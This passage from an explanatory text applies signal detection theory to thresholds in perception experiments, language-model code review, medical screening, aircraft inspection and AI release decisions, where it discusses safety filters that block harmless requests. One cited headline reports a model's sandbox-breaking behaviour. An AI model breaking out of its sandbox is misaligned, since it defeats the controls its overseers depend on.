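The two tasks in Norton and colleagues' experiment help separate these explanations. Observers gave their running average a weight of 58% when naming categories and 74% when setting the line, so they were less conservative with the line. Misjudged distributions and distorted probabilities should affect both tasks equally. Matching can affect only the naming task, because observers setting a line give no category answers to match. But the difference between the tasks was only just significant (p = 0.03), and an observer's conservatism in one task did not predict their conservatism in the other.

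**Distorted weighting.** In choices between gambles, people tend to act as if large probabilities were smaller than they are and as if $100 were worth less than twice $50. Prospect theory, a descriptive theory of such choices, represents this with curves for probability and value. Ackermann and Landy used the standard forms:

w(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

u(V) = V^α

The denominator of w is the same for *p* and 1 − *p*, so it cancels when one takes the odds. The distorted prior odds are the true odds raised to the power γ, and their logarithm is γ times the true one. If errors earn nothing, the logarithm of the reward ratio is likewise multiplied by α. An observer who distorts both quantities and then optimises perfectly will therefore have a shift of

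[γ × ln(prior odds) + α × ln(reward ratio)] / d′

Threshold placement is conservative when γ and α are below 1. Ackermann and Landy took 0.5 for γ and 0.65 for α from earlier studies as reasonable starting values. These values imply more conservatism for probabilities than for rewards, the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues found.

Ackermann and Landy tested the idea more directly. Their subjects first made 400 choices between gambles, such as a small chance of $50 against a larger chance of a smaller sum. These choices were used to estimate each person's γ and α. The subjects then did a visual detection task with unequal probabilities and rewards, and their criteria were not close to the optimal ones given their personal distortions. Ackermann and Landy had excluded six people, one who calculated expected values and five whose strategies didn't fit the curves, so the theory failed even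 among subjects selected because it described their gambling.

Maddox and Bohil proposed in 1998 that people dislike giving an answer that is probably wrong, even when it pays better on average, so they place the criterion between the one that earns the most and the one that makes the fewest errors. When only the priors are unequal, these two criteria are the same, so this preference for accuracy can't explain conservatism about priors. When only the payoffs are unequal, the most accurate criterion is the neutral one, so the preference pulls the observer back toward neutral. This fits the finding that observers are more conservative about payoffs than about priors.

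It also explains why three of Locke's ten observers went beyond the optimal criterion in the conditions where the less likely tilt earned more. The best-paying shift was 0.41 and the most accurate was 1.10, so an observer who gave them equal weight would shift by 0.75. Two of the three stopped between the two criteria, as a compromise requires. But Locke and colleagues show that the shifts still add under a fixed compromise, so it doesn't account for the four observers whose shifts did not add.

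Expected earnings change little near the best criterion, so observers may stop adjusting when further improvement becomes too small to notice. For Locke's observers, each session's bonus came from one randomly chosen trial, at a dollar a point. For someone with a d′ of 1, moving from the neutral criterion to the optimal one raised the expected bonus by about 26 cents when only the priors were unequal, 12 cents when only the payoffs were unequal, and less than 4 cents when the priors and payoffs conflicted. Moving halfway to the optimal criterion achieved more than three-quarters of the gain in each of these conditions.

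Ackermann and Landy found that the slope of the payoff curve at the neutral point predicted where their subjects put the criterion, and that the prediction improved when it used each person's distorted probabilities and values. They concluded that how far people move from the neutral point depends on how much they seem likely to gain by moving. Slope might also explain the unusual result in the earlier poster. In the poster's most extreme conditions, the curve at the neutral point was about a third steeper for unequal rewards than for unequal priors.

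The slope of the payoff curve doesn't explain the Zheng experiment, however. Tripling the reward on one side makes the curve about twice as steep, in points, as tripling the probability, but rewards shifted people's thresholds much less. Slope doesn't explain the failure of additivity either, at least if people shift their thresholds in proportion to it, because in Locke's experiment the slope when priors and payoffs conflicted was exactly the difference between the two separate slopes.

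No single cause accounts for all these results. Overestimation or matching can produce the modest shortfall for probabilities, and a preference for accuracy can add the extra shortfall for rewards. Both observed shifts would follow if Zheng's participants overestimated d′ by 31% and put about a third of the weight on gain and the rest on accuracy. Because this explanation fits two results with two adjustable numbers, it shows only that the combination is possible. Locke and colleagues also conclude that more than one factor is probably involved.

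### Whether conservatism is a mistake

Rahnev and Denison (2018) describe a literature with many examples of people performing almost as well as an ideal observer and many of them falling short. Both conclusions depend on what the researcher counts as ideal. Someone who shifts her threshold by 0.19 for a tripled reward fails to maximise points, but she could be doing exactly what she wants if she also values being right.

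Any criterion would be optimal under some set of costs, so this defence is informative only if the costs are measured independently of the criterion. Ackermann and Landy did this with a gambling task, and the values they measured did not make the subjects' criteria optimal. Nobody in these experiments independently measured the value of being right, so a preference for accuracy could be either a bias or a legitimate goal. The distinction matters little for an airport, because a screener who would rather be right than prevent the worst outcome is using the wrong costs for the job, even if they are sensible for her.

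### Misses when targets are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described a different problem in their 2005 *Nature* paper, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. People miss a target more often when it rarely appears than when it is common. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. It isn't an underreaction to the prior, because someone who ignored the prior would keep the same criterion and miss the same share of targets however rare they became.

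When targets become rarer and nothing else changes, the optimal rule produces a higher miss rate. With a d′ of 2 and equal error costs, the optimal observer misses 16% of targets when half the cases contain one, and 83% when only 2% do. A conservative observer who shifts the criterion only half as far as is optimal still misses 49% at 2% prevalence, which is a large low-prevalence effect. The effect is harmful where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, because the higher cost of a miss should then bring the criterion back down.

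The experiments on rewards suggest that costs may not lower the inspector's criterion far enough. Suppose that, with a 2% prior and a 100-to-1 cost ratio, he made 76% of the optimal shift for probability and 28% of the optimal shift for reward, as in the first column of figures for Zheng's early cues. The rarity of danger would raise his criterion by 1.49 instead of 1.95, and the cost of a miss would lower it by only 0.63 instead of 2.30. His criterion would be 1.85, which is above the neutral point, while the optimal criterion of 0.64 is below it. He would miss 44% of the dangerous systems instead of 9%, and his expected loss would be 0.91 instead of 0.43. Both shifts would be conservative, but the resulting criterion would not be, because his response to cost is so much weaker than his response to probability. This extrapolates from ratios of 3 to 1, and nobody has tested it at 100 to 1.

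In visual search, a screener must judge each suspicious object and also decide when to stop looking, a decision that the simple theory leaves out. If she stops before her eyes reach a knife, she misses it however low her criterion for calling something a knife. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded in 2010 that changes in prevalence reveal two separate criteria in visual search. Telling screeners to be more suspicious of what they see might therefore help less than making them look for longer.

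### Language models given priors and costs

Language models that review computer code face the same kind of decision. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) studied four of them: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 running in Codex. They gave the models 720 proposed software changes, called patches, half of which had failed a set of tests. The models had to state the probability that a patch would fail and then accept or reject it. Here a failing patch is the danger, rejecting it is the action, and accepting it is a miss.

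Some prompts included a card that read "warning" or "clear", with a stated reliability of 55%, 80% or 95%. A warning therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, 4 or 19, and a clear card had the reciprocal. The experimenters could also change the stated prior or the stated costs without changing the patch or the card. A lower prior should reduce the stated probability of failure. A higher cost for misses should not change that probability but should lower the cutoff for rejecting, from 50% with equal costs to 9.1% when a miss is ten times as bad.

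The models responded to the prior in the right direction. Lowering it from 50% to 10% reduced the average stated probability by 9 to 24 percentage points. We can't tell from these averages whether the models were conservative, because the correct reduction depends on the starting probability. It is 40 points for a patch that starts at 50%, and about 25 for one that starts at 30%.

When the prompt changed from equal costs to 10 to 1, the models' stated probabilities for the same patch also changed, by 13.6 to 16.9 points on average. Most of this was ordinary inconsistency, since the models also gave different answers to identical prompts. The change in costs added 2 to 7 points to that variation, a clear effect for three models and an uncertain one for DeepSeek. In 160 matched cases per model, three models lowered their average estimate by 7 to 10 points, while Grok's hardly changed.

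The cutoff itself may be one cause, since the prompt displayed it next to the costs. When the prompt included the number 9.1%, Mistral gave exactly that probability after a clear card in 37 of 80 cases, compared with none of the 80 matched cases without the number. Because the cost and the cutoff always changed together, the experiment can't show which of them moved the estimates.

At a cost ratio of 10 to 1, each model's decisions lost between 1.4 and 3.7 units per pair of patches, whereas rejecting every patch would have lost 1. The experimenters then applied the 9.1% cutoff in code to the probabilities the same models had given under equal costs. This reduced the loss to between 1.00 and 1.13, still no better than rejecting every patch. With even priors and this cost ratio, β* is 0.1, so accepting a patch requires evidence at least ten times as probable from a good patch as from a bad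 one. A second model that screened the test patches gave clear labels with a likelihood ratio of only about 0.7.

People also mix probabilities and payoffs. Locke's observers reported high or low confidence that each answer was correct. That confidence should depend on the priors but not the payoffs. Some observers ignored both, while others became more confident in whichever answer paid more. Only one of the ten was best described by a model in which confidence followed the priors alone, and even that person underreacted to them. An organisation that asks an expert or a language model for a probability may therefore get a more useful one if it asks before mentioning the payoffs.

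### Rare dangers and expert judgment

The human experiments used values of β* between about 1/4 and 4, and observers made hundreds of similar judgments for small sums of money. In airport screening, the prior odds and the cost ratio are both far more extreme, and they push the criterion in opposite directions. In the closest laboratory test of that conflict, two of Locke's conditions set a 3-to-1 prior against a 2-to-1 reward, and some observers combined even these milder ratios incorrectly.

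Experts might do better than these observers because they know their evidence well, or worse because they seldom learn whether they were right. Some evidence suggests that expertise doesn't remove the influence of a target's rarity. Evans and colleagues reported in 2011 that the prevalence of abnormalities influences cytologists' error rates in cervical cancer screening.

Measuring an expert's β under natural conditions is often impractical. It requires her hit rate, and researchers need around 100 confirmed dangerous cases to estimate that to within about ten percentage points. At three firearms per million bags, finding 100 firearms would take some 30 million bags. Inserting artificial targets, as many airports do, provides enough cases but changes the prior, which can itself move the criterion. When a danger has never occurred, or nobody has agreed what value to assign to a catastrophic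 miss, β* is unknown, so an experimenter who measured her β perfectly still could not tell whether it was too high.

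## The rule in diagnostic medicine

Medicine can supply many of the numbers that β* requires. Doctors see thousands of patients with the same disease, surgery or time often shows who had it, and researchers can measure harm in units such as years of life. In the 1960s the radiologist Lee Lusted brought signal detection theory into medicine. Over the following decades he and others worked out how to set thresholds for scans and blood tests, and applied the same reasoning to aircraft inspections. They also found that the people who ran such tests had seldom chosen a threshold deliberately.

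### Lusted, Metz and the reading of X-rays

Soon after the Second World War, radiologists compared four X-ray techniques to find the best one for tuberculosis screening. Such comparisons are hard to interpret when one technique produces both more hits and more false alarms. Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine*, use ROC curves to tell whether the images are clearer or the observer is just more willing to report disease.

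Lusted valued the curve for the same reason. In a 1971 article for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, he also proposed that doctors quantify their uncertainty about a diagnosis and their preferences among its consequences. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) wrote in the same journal that the best cutoff for a test depends on whether the physician is concerned with health costs, financial costs or the information the test provides.

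Medicine has its own names for most of the quantities in the rule.

| Detection theory | Medicine |
|---|---|
| Prior probability of danger | Prevalence among the people tested |
| Hit rate | Sensitivity |
| False-alarm rate | 1 − specificity |
| Miss | False negative |
| Probability of danger after an alarm | Positive predictive value |

Metz and his co-authors derived the usual threshold and added the cost of the test itself, including money, radiation and the risk of complications. Compared with doing nothing, the average benefit per patient is

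prevalence × C_M × sensitivity − (1 − prevalence) × C_FA × (1 − specificity) − cost of the test

The last term is the same at every cutoff, so it doesn't affect which cutoff is best, but it can make the test a bad idea at any cutoff. The formula also assumes that a doctor with no test result would leave the patient untreated. Metz and his co-authors give the bite of a possibly rabid dog as an exception, since a doctor who knows nothing more should treat the patient.

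*Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (Metz, 1979) compares two imaginary tests on 1,200 patients, 200 of whom have a disease. Test A finds 140 of the 200 and raises 100 false alarms. Test B finds 80 and raises 40 false alarms. Both give the right answer for 1,040 patients, or 87%, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. Choosing A over B means 60 fewer misses and 60 more false alarms, so A is better if a miss is worse than a false alarm.

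### A screening test measured in years of life

The US National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* works through an example with a slow-growing cancer. Early detection lengthens a patient's life by an average of 0.5 years. A false positive shortens it by an average of 0.05 years, perhaps because many of the people screened have severe lung disease, which makes surgery riskier. C_M is therefore 0.5 years and C_FA is 0.05 years.

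If 10% of the people screened have the cancer, the best slope on the ROC curve is

β* = (0.90 / 0.10) × (0.05 / 0.5) = 0.90

On the National Academies' curve, this slope corresponds to a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 17%. If only 1% have the cancer, the calculation becomes

β* = (0.99 / 0.01) × (0.05 / 0.5) = 9.9

The best point is then much further down the curve, with a sensitivity of 42% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The next table applies both cutoffs to 10,000 people at each prevalence.

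| Prevalence | Cutoff | Cancers found | False alarms | Years gained | Years lost | Net years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Lenient (0.90) | 800 | 1,530 | 400 | 76.5 | +323.5 |
| 10% | Strict (9.9) | 420 | 90 | 210 | 4.5 | +205.5 |
| 1% | Lenient (0.90) | 80 | 1,683 | 40 | 84.15 | −44.15 |
| 1% | Strict (9.9) | 42 | 99 | 21 | 4.95 | +16.05 |

A clinic that used the first population's lenient cutoff in the second population would shorten lives on average, even though the test and the treatment were the same. That cutoff does more harm than good at any prevalence below about 2.1%. The strict cutoff is the better choice in the second population, even though it misses 58 of the 100 cancers there.

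These totals leave out the burden of the test itself, such as radiation exposure and a morning at the clinic. At 10% prevalence, screening with the best cutoff gains an average of about 12 days of life per person, which easily outweighs a small burden. At 1% prevalence the average gain is about 14 hours, so a burden equivalent to losing 14 hours of life per person would cancel it.

### Two thresholds for a mammogram

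In the example from Swets and colleagues, the radiologist lowered her threshold from a 5% to a 2% probability of cancer. Her hit rate rose from 80% to 95% and her false-alarm rate from 20% to 50%, so the two thresholds are equally good when β* is 15/30, or 0.5.

The cost ratio that gives this β* depends on where she works. Swets and colleagues suggest a prevalence of about 3% in general screening and 33% in a hospital that receives women with symptoms. Among 10,000 screened women, the lower threshold finds 45 more cancers and raises 2,910 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than about 65 times as bad as a false alarm. Among 10,000 women at the referral hospital, it finds 495 more cancers and raises 2,010 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is at least just over 4 times as bad.

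The screening result conflicts with the thresholds. By the formula for the posterior cutoff, a 5% threshold suits a cost ratio of 19, and a 2% threshold suits a ratio of 49. A radiologist with a ratio of 55 should therefore prefer 2% to 5%, but 5% is better by the counts, because only 45 of the 2,955 extra women (1.5%) have cancer. She gave each of them a probability between 2% and 5%, so her estimates are too high for this population. The figures are consistent only if the prevalence is between about 4% and 9.5%.

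Swets and colleagues offered these numbers only as an illustration, so the conflict doesn't weaken their argument. But a radiologist who learned to estimate probabilities at a referral hospital and then moved to a screening clinic could make the same mistake. She would need to correct her probabilities for the lower prevalence before comparing them with any cutoff.

In one experiment, general radiologists read 118 mammograms in their usual way, then read them again months later with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. With this help, their hit rate rose from 67% to 80% at a false-alarm rate of 20%. They could instead have kept the 67% hit rate and reduced the false-alarm rate to 8%. In 1,000 cases at a referral hospital where 32% of patients have cancer, that is a choice between finding 42 more cancers and avoiding 82 false alarms. Finding the extra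 cancers is the better choice if a miss is over twice as bad as a false alarm.

After the study, surgeons adopted a less invasive needle biopsy, which made a false alarm less harmful. Swets and colleagues think radiologists may have lowered their thresholds in response, in line with the rule, and that the computer's help might then be worth less than the experiment suggested.

### HIV tests designed for donated blood

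Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, complained that people in many important fields did not appreciate even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation. His two examples were HIV tests and inspections for dangerous flaws in aircraft.

The HIV screening tests of the 1980s measured the optical density of a treated blood sample, a continuous quantity, and each manufacturer chose the cutoff density for a positive result. Swets and colleagues found no published reasons for these choices, although there was some suggestion that the manufacturers had aimed to maximize the number of correct results. Three widely used tests performed as follows on the same set of samples.

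| Test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Slope of the ROC curve at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 17% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 92% | 5% | 1.20 |
| 3 | 79% | 12% | 1.15 |

Test 3 has fewer hits and more false alarms than Test 2, so no prevalence or set of costs could justify preferring it at these thresholds. Tests 1 and 2 are about equally accurate overall, but Test 1 has slightly more hits and more than three times as many false alarms. Each of these two tests' thresholds could suit some purpose, but regulators had approved both tests for the same settings.

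The manufacturers had set the thresholds when laboratories used the tests on donated blood. In that setting, a false alarm wasted a pint of blood, while a miss could infect a patient. Doctors later used the same tests, with the same thresholds, to diagnose people. The next table shows how common infection was in four groups, using estimates that Swets and colleagues report. It also shows how much worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm for the thresholds of Tests 1 and 2 to be optimal.

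| Group | Infected per 100,000 | β* if both errors are equally bad | Cost ratio implied by Test 1 | Cost ratio implied by Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk blood donors | 30 | 3,332 | 8,300 | 2,800 |
| High-risk blood donors | 95 | 1,052 | 2,600 | 880 |
| Military recruits | 150 | 666 | 1,700 | 550 |
| Methadone-clinic visitors | 45,000 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

A ratio in the thousands is plausible for donated blood. At a methadone clinic, however, using Test 2's threshold amounts to treating a missed infection as no worse than sending an uninfected person for further tests. If a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm in every group, β* would range from 33 for low-risk donors to 0.012 at the clinic. Swets and colleagues estimate that adjusting the threshold for these differences in prevalence, with costs held constant, would change both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate by roughly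 50 percentage points.

A second test doesn't necessarily solve the problem of rarity. According to one 1991 calculation, an employee at a company where 0.3% of employees were infected had only a 13% chance of having the virus after testing positive on both a screening test and a more expensive confirmatory test. The two positive results together had a likelihood ratio of about 50, which is strong evidence, but the prior odds against infection were 332 to 1.

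Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) reported in *Better Decisions through Science* that more accurate confirmatory tests soon made false positive diagnoses rare and that new drugs made early diagnosis far more valuable. The better tests increased the likelihood ratio of a confirmed positive, and the new drugs raised C_M, which lowered β*. Swets and colleagues concluded that the difficult decision was now whom to test rather than whom to call positive, and they argued for screening almost every adult.

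Better thresholds were available before then. Around 1990, someone offered a drug company software that would have let physicians calculate the right threshold for its test in their own clinics, but the company declined.

### Cracks in aircraft wings

Aircraft inspectors look for metal fatigue with ultrasound or with eddy currents, which are electric currents that a crack disturbs. With either method, a technician decides whether a pattern on a display shows a crack. A miss can kill everyone on board, while a false alarm takes a plane out of service. This difference in harm favours a lenient threshold, but cracks are so rare that a lenient threshold can ground an unworkable number of sound planes.

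In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, in a study nicknamed "Have Cracks, Will Travel". There, 121 technicians inspected the specimens with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents. Each gave a yes or no for every specimen, so each technician's results can be plotted as one point on an ROC graph. The points covered almost the whole usable area. Some technicians raised practically no false alarms, while others reported cracks in nearly every sound specimen. Nobody had given them a common threshold, so each used their own.

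The rule would have replaced these private thresholds with a single β* for each type of part, based on how often it cracks and how serious each error is. But the bases also differed in accuracy, which the rule would not have corrected. The average area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect discrimination, ranged from about 95% at the best base to 55% at the worst. If the evidence is normally distributed with equal variances, those areas correspond to d′ values of 2.3 and 0.18. If β* is 2, technicians at the best base should set their criterion 0.3 standard deviations above the neutral point, and those at the worst base should set theirs 3.9 standard deviations above it. Technicians at the worst base should therefore practically never report a crack, which makes their inspections worthless for this decision. The Air Force would do better to teach them what the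 technicians at the best base look for. Swets and colleagues report no sign in the published literature that anyone responded to the study.

False alarms in the cockpit may also make pilots slower to respond to later alarms. Sensors warn pilots of nearby planes, failing engines and dangerous winds, but these dangers are rare and the sensors are only moderately accurate. Officials have asked whether pilots will keep responding quickly if only one alarm in 20 is true. If they won't, each false alarm makes a later miss more likely, and C_FA should include that harm as well as the disruption of a needless manoeuvre. Yet buyers of these systems commonly specified a high hit rate and set no requirement for false alarms.

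### Verified outcomes, prevalence and values

To measure sensitivity and specificity, researchers need to know which patients had the disease. For cancer, the best evidence usually comes from analyzing tissue from surgery or autopsy. Patients who test negative rarely have surgery, so researchers often have to follow them for years to see whether symptoms appear. Metz and his co-authors considered this unavoidable, since nobody can score a diagnosis without knowing the right answer. Where no such reference standard exists, statisticians have to estimate the error rates indirectly. In aircraft inspection, the only reliable way to find every crack is to cut up the specimens, which then can't be used to compare the next technique.

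How diagnoses are verified can bias the results. If doctors use a scan to help decide who has cancer and then test the scan against their decisions, they are partly comparing it with itself, and it will look too accurate. If they include only patients who had surgery, they will tend to select advanced cases that are easy to see. Metz therefore asks that the standard for verifying diagnoses be independent of the test and much more reliable than it, though it need not be perfect.

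He thought that about 100 clinical cases could support useful qualitative conclusions, although a sample that small leaves much uncertainty about any one point on the curve.

Once there are verified cases to count, prevalence is easier to measure than the values of the outcomes, but it must be the prevalence among the people who will take the test. To value the outcomes, Metz and his co-authors say, a single scale would have to combine life expectancy, freedom from pain, complications and expense. Adding even risks of the same kind can give the wrong total, because a person can die only once. Two separate 1% risks of death make almost exactly a 2% risk, but two 60% risks make 84%, not 120%. Their formula adds the cost of the test to the cost of its consequences, so it is a good approximation only when the risks of death are small.

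### Patients who value outcomes differently

A single cutoff applies the same values to every patient. In the cancer-screening example, the patient loses 0.05 years to a false positive, partly because of lung disease, so the posterior cutoff is 0.05/0.55, or 9.1%. For someone with healthy lungs who would lose only 0.01 years, the cutoff is about 2%. Patients may also differ in how much they fear surgery or value an extra six months of life.

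Metz and his co-authors reply that researchers need to measure the ROC curve only once, and each patient or hospital can then choose a different point on it. They call assigning the values "an inescapable responsibility of the physician, the patient, and society".

Using each patient's own cutoff works best when the doctor and patient decide together, because they can compare the probability the laboratory reports with that cutoff. It works less well for a national programme that sends everyone the same letter, though the programme could still use separate cutoffs for groups with clearly different risks, such as people with and without lung disease.

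### Error rates that change with the mix of cases

Sensitivity and specificity don't depend directly on how common a disease is, but they do depend on the mix of cases. Metz warns that if early disease is harder to detect than advanced disease, the ROC curve will depend on the proportions of each among the patients studied. Suppose a scan detects 90% of advanced tumours and 50% of early ones. Its sensitivity is 80% in a hospital where three-quarters of the tumours are advanced, and 60% in a screening clinic where three-quarters are early. Adjusting the prior for the clinic's lower prevalence would not correct the error of using the hospital's sensitivity there.

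The same thing can happen among healthy patients, because some have harmless conditions that look like disease. Comparisons between tests can also mislead. In a hypothetical example from Metz and his co-authors, one liver scanner is better at finding cancer that has spread diffusely, and another is better at finding single nodules. A study that mixes both kinds might correctly find the scanners equally good for that mixture, but the conclusion would be wrong for a hospital that sees mainly one kind.

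In a 1991 mammography study that Swets and colleagues describe, a computer's help improved the radiologists' hit rate or false-alarm rate by about 5 percentage points across all 146 cases, and by about 16 points in the 56 most difficult cases. A hospital that uses the computer only for difficult images should therefore expect lower accuracy than the overall figures suggest, but a greater benefit from the help.

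The standard answer is to keep measuring error rates on cases like those the test will be used on. Swets and colleagues recommend prediction rules that update themselves as each hospital collects verified cases, but in 2000 they knew of few in routine use. A hospital with few verified cases has to choose between a precise estimate from other hospitals' patients and a rough one from its own.

### Disputed costs

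Many medical researchers avoid the rule because they can't agree on C_M and C_FA. Hwang, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Finding the Optimal Threshold of a Parametric ROC Curve*, say that the medical literature rarely uses the cost-based threshold because the cost of medical consequences is hard to obtain. They propose that practitioners instead choose weights for sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1, and use the threshold that maximises the weighted sum.

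Weighting sensitivity and specificity still implies relative costs for misses and false alarms, however. Giving specificity a weight of 0.7 and sensitivity 0.3 is the same as choosing a β* of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. At 10% prevalence, this implies that a miss is 3.9 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 1% prevalence 42 times. Youden's index, which gives both a weight of one half, also implies relative costs.

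Swets and colleagues reply more generally that every threshold implies some set of costs, so the only choice is whether to state them. They welcome the criticism that stating the costs invites because it can lead to a better threshold, whereas an appeal to intuition gives critics nothing to examine. They acknowledge that people in some fields will continue to leave the costs vague, and that judges are especially reluctant to name them. No court, for example, has said how many harmless people a hospital may detain to prevent one violent patient from going free.

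Choosing a policy often does not require an exact ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a false alarm. One statistical rule for predicting violence sorted men from a maximum-security hospital in Canada into two groups. Over an average of about seven years after their release, 115 of the 209 men in the high-risk group committed a new violent offence, as did 76 of the 409 in the low-risk group. Detaining the high-risk men would prevent 115 misses and add 94 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is at least 0.82 times as bad as a false alarm. Detaining the low-risk men as well would prevent another 76 misses and add another 333 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 4.4 times as bad. Two judges whose ratios differed fivefold could therefore both support detaining only the high-risk group. A judge who thought a violent offence was ten times as bad as a needless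 detention would favour detaining both groups, and more precise calculation could not resolve that disagreement.

### Hard-to-place kidneys

A recent proposal for clinical AI states its costs explicitly. In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys that US surgeons recovered from deceased donors were never transplanted. Coordinators must offer each kidney to candidates in a fixed order of priority, and it deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept it. They can save time by offering a kidney out of sequence, but this bypasses candidates with higher priority. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which kidneys no one would accept within the first 100 offers.

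Here the danger is that a kidney is hard to place, and the action is to offer it out of sequence. Pollack and colleagues assign a loss of 1 to a miss and 0.5 to bypassing the queue needlessly. The posterior cutoff is 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3, so the model should recommend offering a kidney out of sequence when it has more than a one-in-three chance of being hard to place.

They tested the models on 21,574 kidneys not used in training. Among the 18,556 with a fairly good score on the standard measure of donor quality, the most accurate model flagged 3,300 of the 4,944 that had been hard to place, or 67%. It also wrongly flagged 1,870 of the other 13,612, or 14%. A rule based on the quality score alone found 485 fewer of the hard-to-place kidneys and raised 1,111 more false alarms. With the two kinds of error weighted as stated, the model's total loss is 2,579 units, 29% lower than the score's loss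 of about 3,620.

Pollack and colleagues also wanted to know when to trust a prediction. They gave two simpler models a 99% confidence interval for each probability and let a model recommend an action only if the whole interval was on one side of the cutoff. Together, these models settled 93.5% of cases. The remaining 6.5%, where both models abstained or they disagreed, would go to a human expert in practice, although in the study the most accurate model decided them. Deferral is a third action, and the cutoff formula leaves out its consequences. If the interval includes the cutoff but the best estimate is clearly on one side, an expert's review is worthwhile only if its chance of changing the decision justifies the delay, during which the kidney deteriorates.

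The value of 0.5 is a judgment about fairness, and earlier research had found socioeconomic differences among the people who receive kidneys out of sequence. Someone who thought bypassing the queue was as bad as leaving a hard-to-place kidney in it would raise the cutoff from one-third to one-half. The outcomes are also less certain than the result of a tissue sample. The records show which kidneys surgeons accepted, but not whether a surgeon would have accepted a discarded kidney if coordinators had offered it out of sequence. Some hard-to-place kidneys also reach patients eventually through the normal queue. A miss in this data is therefore a kidney at risk of being discarded, and the actual harm depends on how many of those kidneys a faster offer would save.

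## Judging an AI system dangerous by the rule

A company deciding whether to release a new AI model faces the same kind of decision as a doctor or an aircraft inspector. The model is either dangerous or acceptable, the company either holds it back or releases it, and the evidence is uncertain. Under the rule, the company should hold the model back when the likelihood ratio exceeds β*. Doctors and inspectors can count earlier cases of the danger they look for, but the company has few or none. Much of its evidence comes from tests that the model passes, and passing can be strong evidence about common harms but very weak evidence about rare ones.

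### The parts of a release decision

"Dangerous" needs a definition that two people could check. For example, a system could count as dangerous if it produces a named harm at more than a stated rate, such as working attack code in more than 1% of attempts of a specified kind. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for a proposed AI that would make predictions without pursuing goals. It calls a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its safeguards would cause a specified harmful event with a probability above a set limit.

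| Part of the rule | Release decision |
|---|---|
| Danger present | The system causes the named harm above the stated rate |
| Acting | Withholding the system or restricting its use |
| Evidence | Test results, monitoring records and incidents |
| Prior | How probable danger is before the company sees that evidence |
| Miss | Releasing a dangerous system |
| False alarm | Holding back an acceptable one |

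The miss cost depends on how widely the system will be used. A harm rate of 0.01% means 100,000 harmful outputs over a billion uses, but only one over 10,000 uses. The false-alarm cost is whatever users and the company lose by going without an acceptable system.

Restriction is often the more practical action. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two forms of the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards and organisations must apply to use it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic had no plan to release an internal system called Model 2. Safeguards change what users can get from a model, so the same model could be acceptable as Fable 5.2 but dangerous if everyone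 had Mythos 5.2. The definition of danger therefore has to cover the model, its safeguards and its users together.

### One model and millions of outputs

A company can apply the rule once to a whole model, or millions of times a day to single outputs. Bengio and colleagues' proposal combines a limit for the whole predictor with a guardrail that checks each answer. The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answer.

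In *Removable Defects*, Qian (2026) works out the costs for single tasks. A specialised program either handles a task itself or passes it to someone more competent. Handling an ordinary task earns *g*, handling a potentially fatal one loses *L*, and passing either kind to someone else loses *p*. The miss cost is therefore *L* − *p* and the false-alarm cost is *g* + *p*. If *g* is 1, *p* is 2, *L* is 10,000 and one task in 100,000 is fatal, β* is about 30, so the program should pass a task to someone else only if its features are at least 30 times as probable in a fatal task as in an ordinary one. If *L* rises to 100,000, β* falls to about 3. Qian concludes that designers must be able to reset the threshold when the stakes change.

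Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had safeguards that sent requests on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests, and reports that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose they triggered in exactly 5% of sessions, that one session in 100,000 was a real attack, and that they caught every attack. They would interrupt almost 5,000 harmless sessions for each attack. This is worthwhile only if missing an attack is at least about 5,000 times as bad as interrupting a harmless session, which is plausible because an interrupted user still gets an answer from the weaker model.

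When the rule is applied to a whole model, a false alarm deprives every user of that model. The prior is the probability that the model is dangerous, not the share of requests that are attacks. A company could be nearly certain that a model is acceptable and still have good reason to block some of its outputs.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. A company can reduce blocking by building a better detector or by raising the threshold of the old one. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean a better detector, but confirming that requires the hit rates of both versions against the same attacks. For another model, Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System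 Card* (2026) describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" while the company works on false positives, which means it is using a lower threshold until it can improve the ROC curve.

### How strong a clean run is

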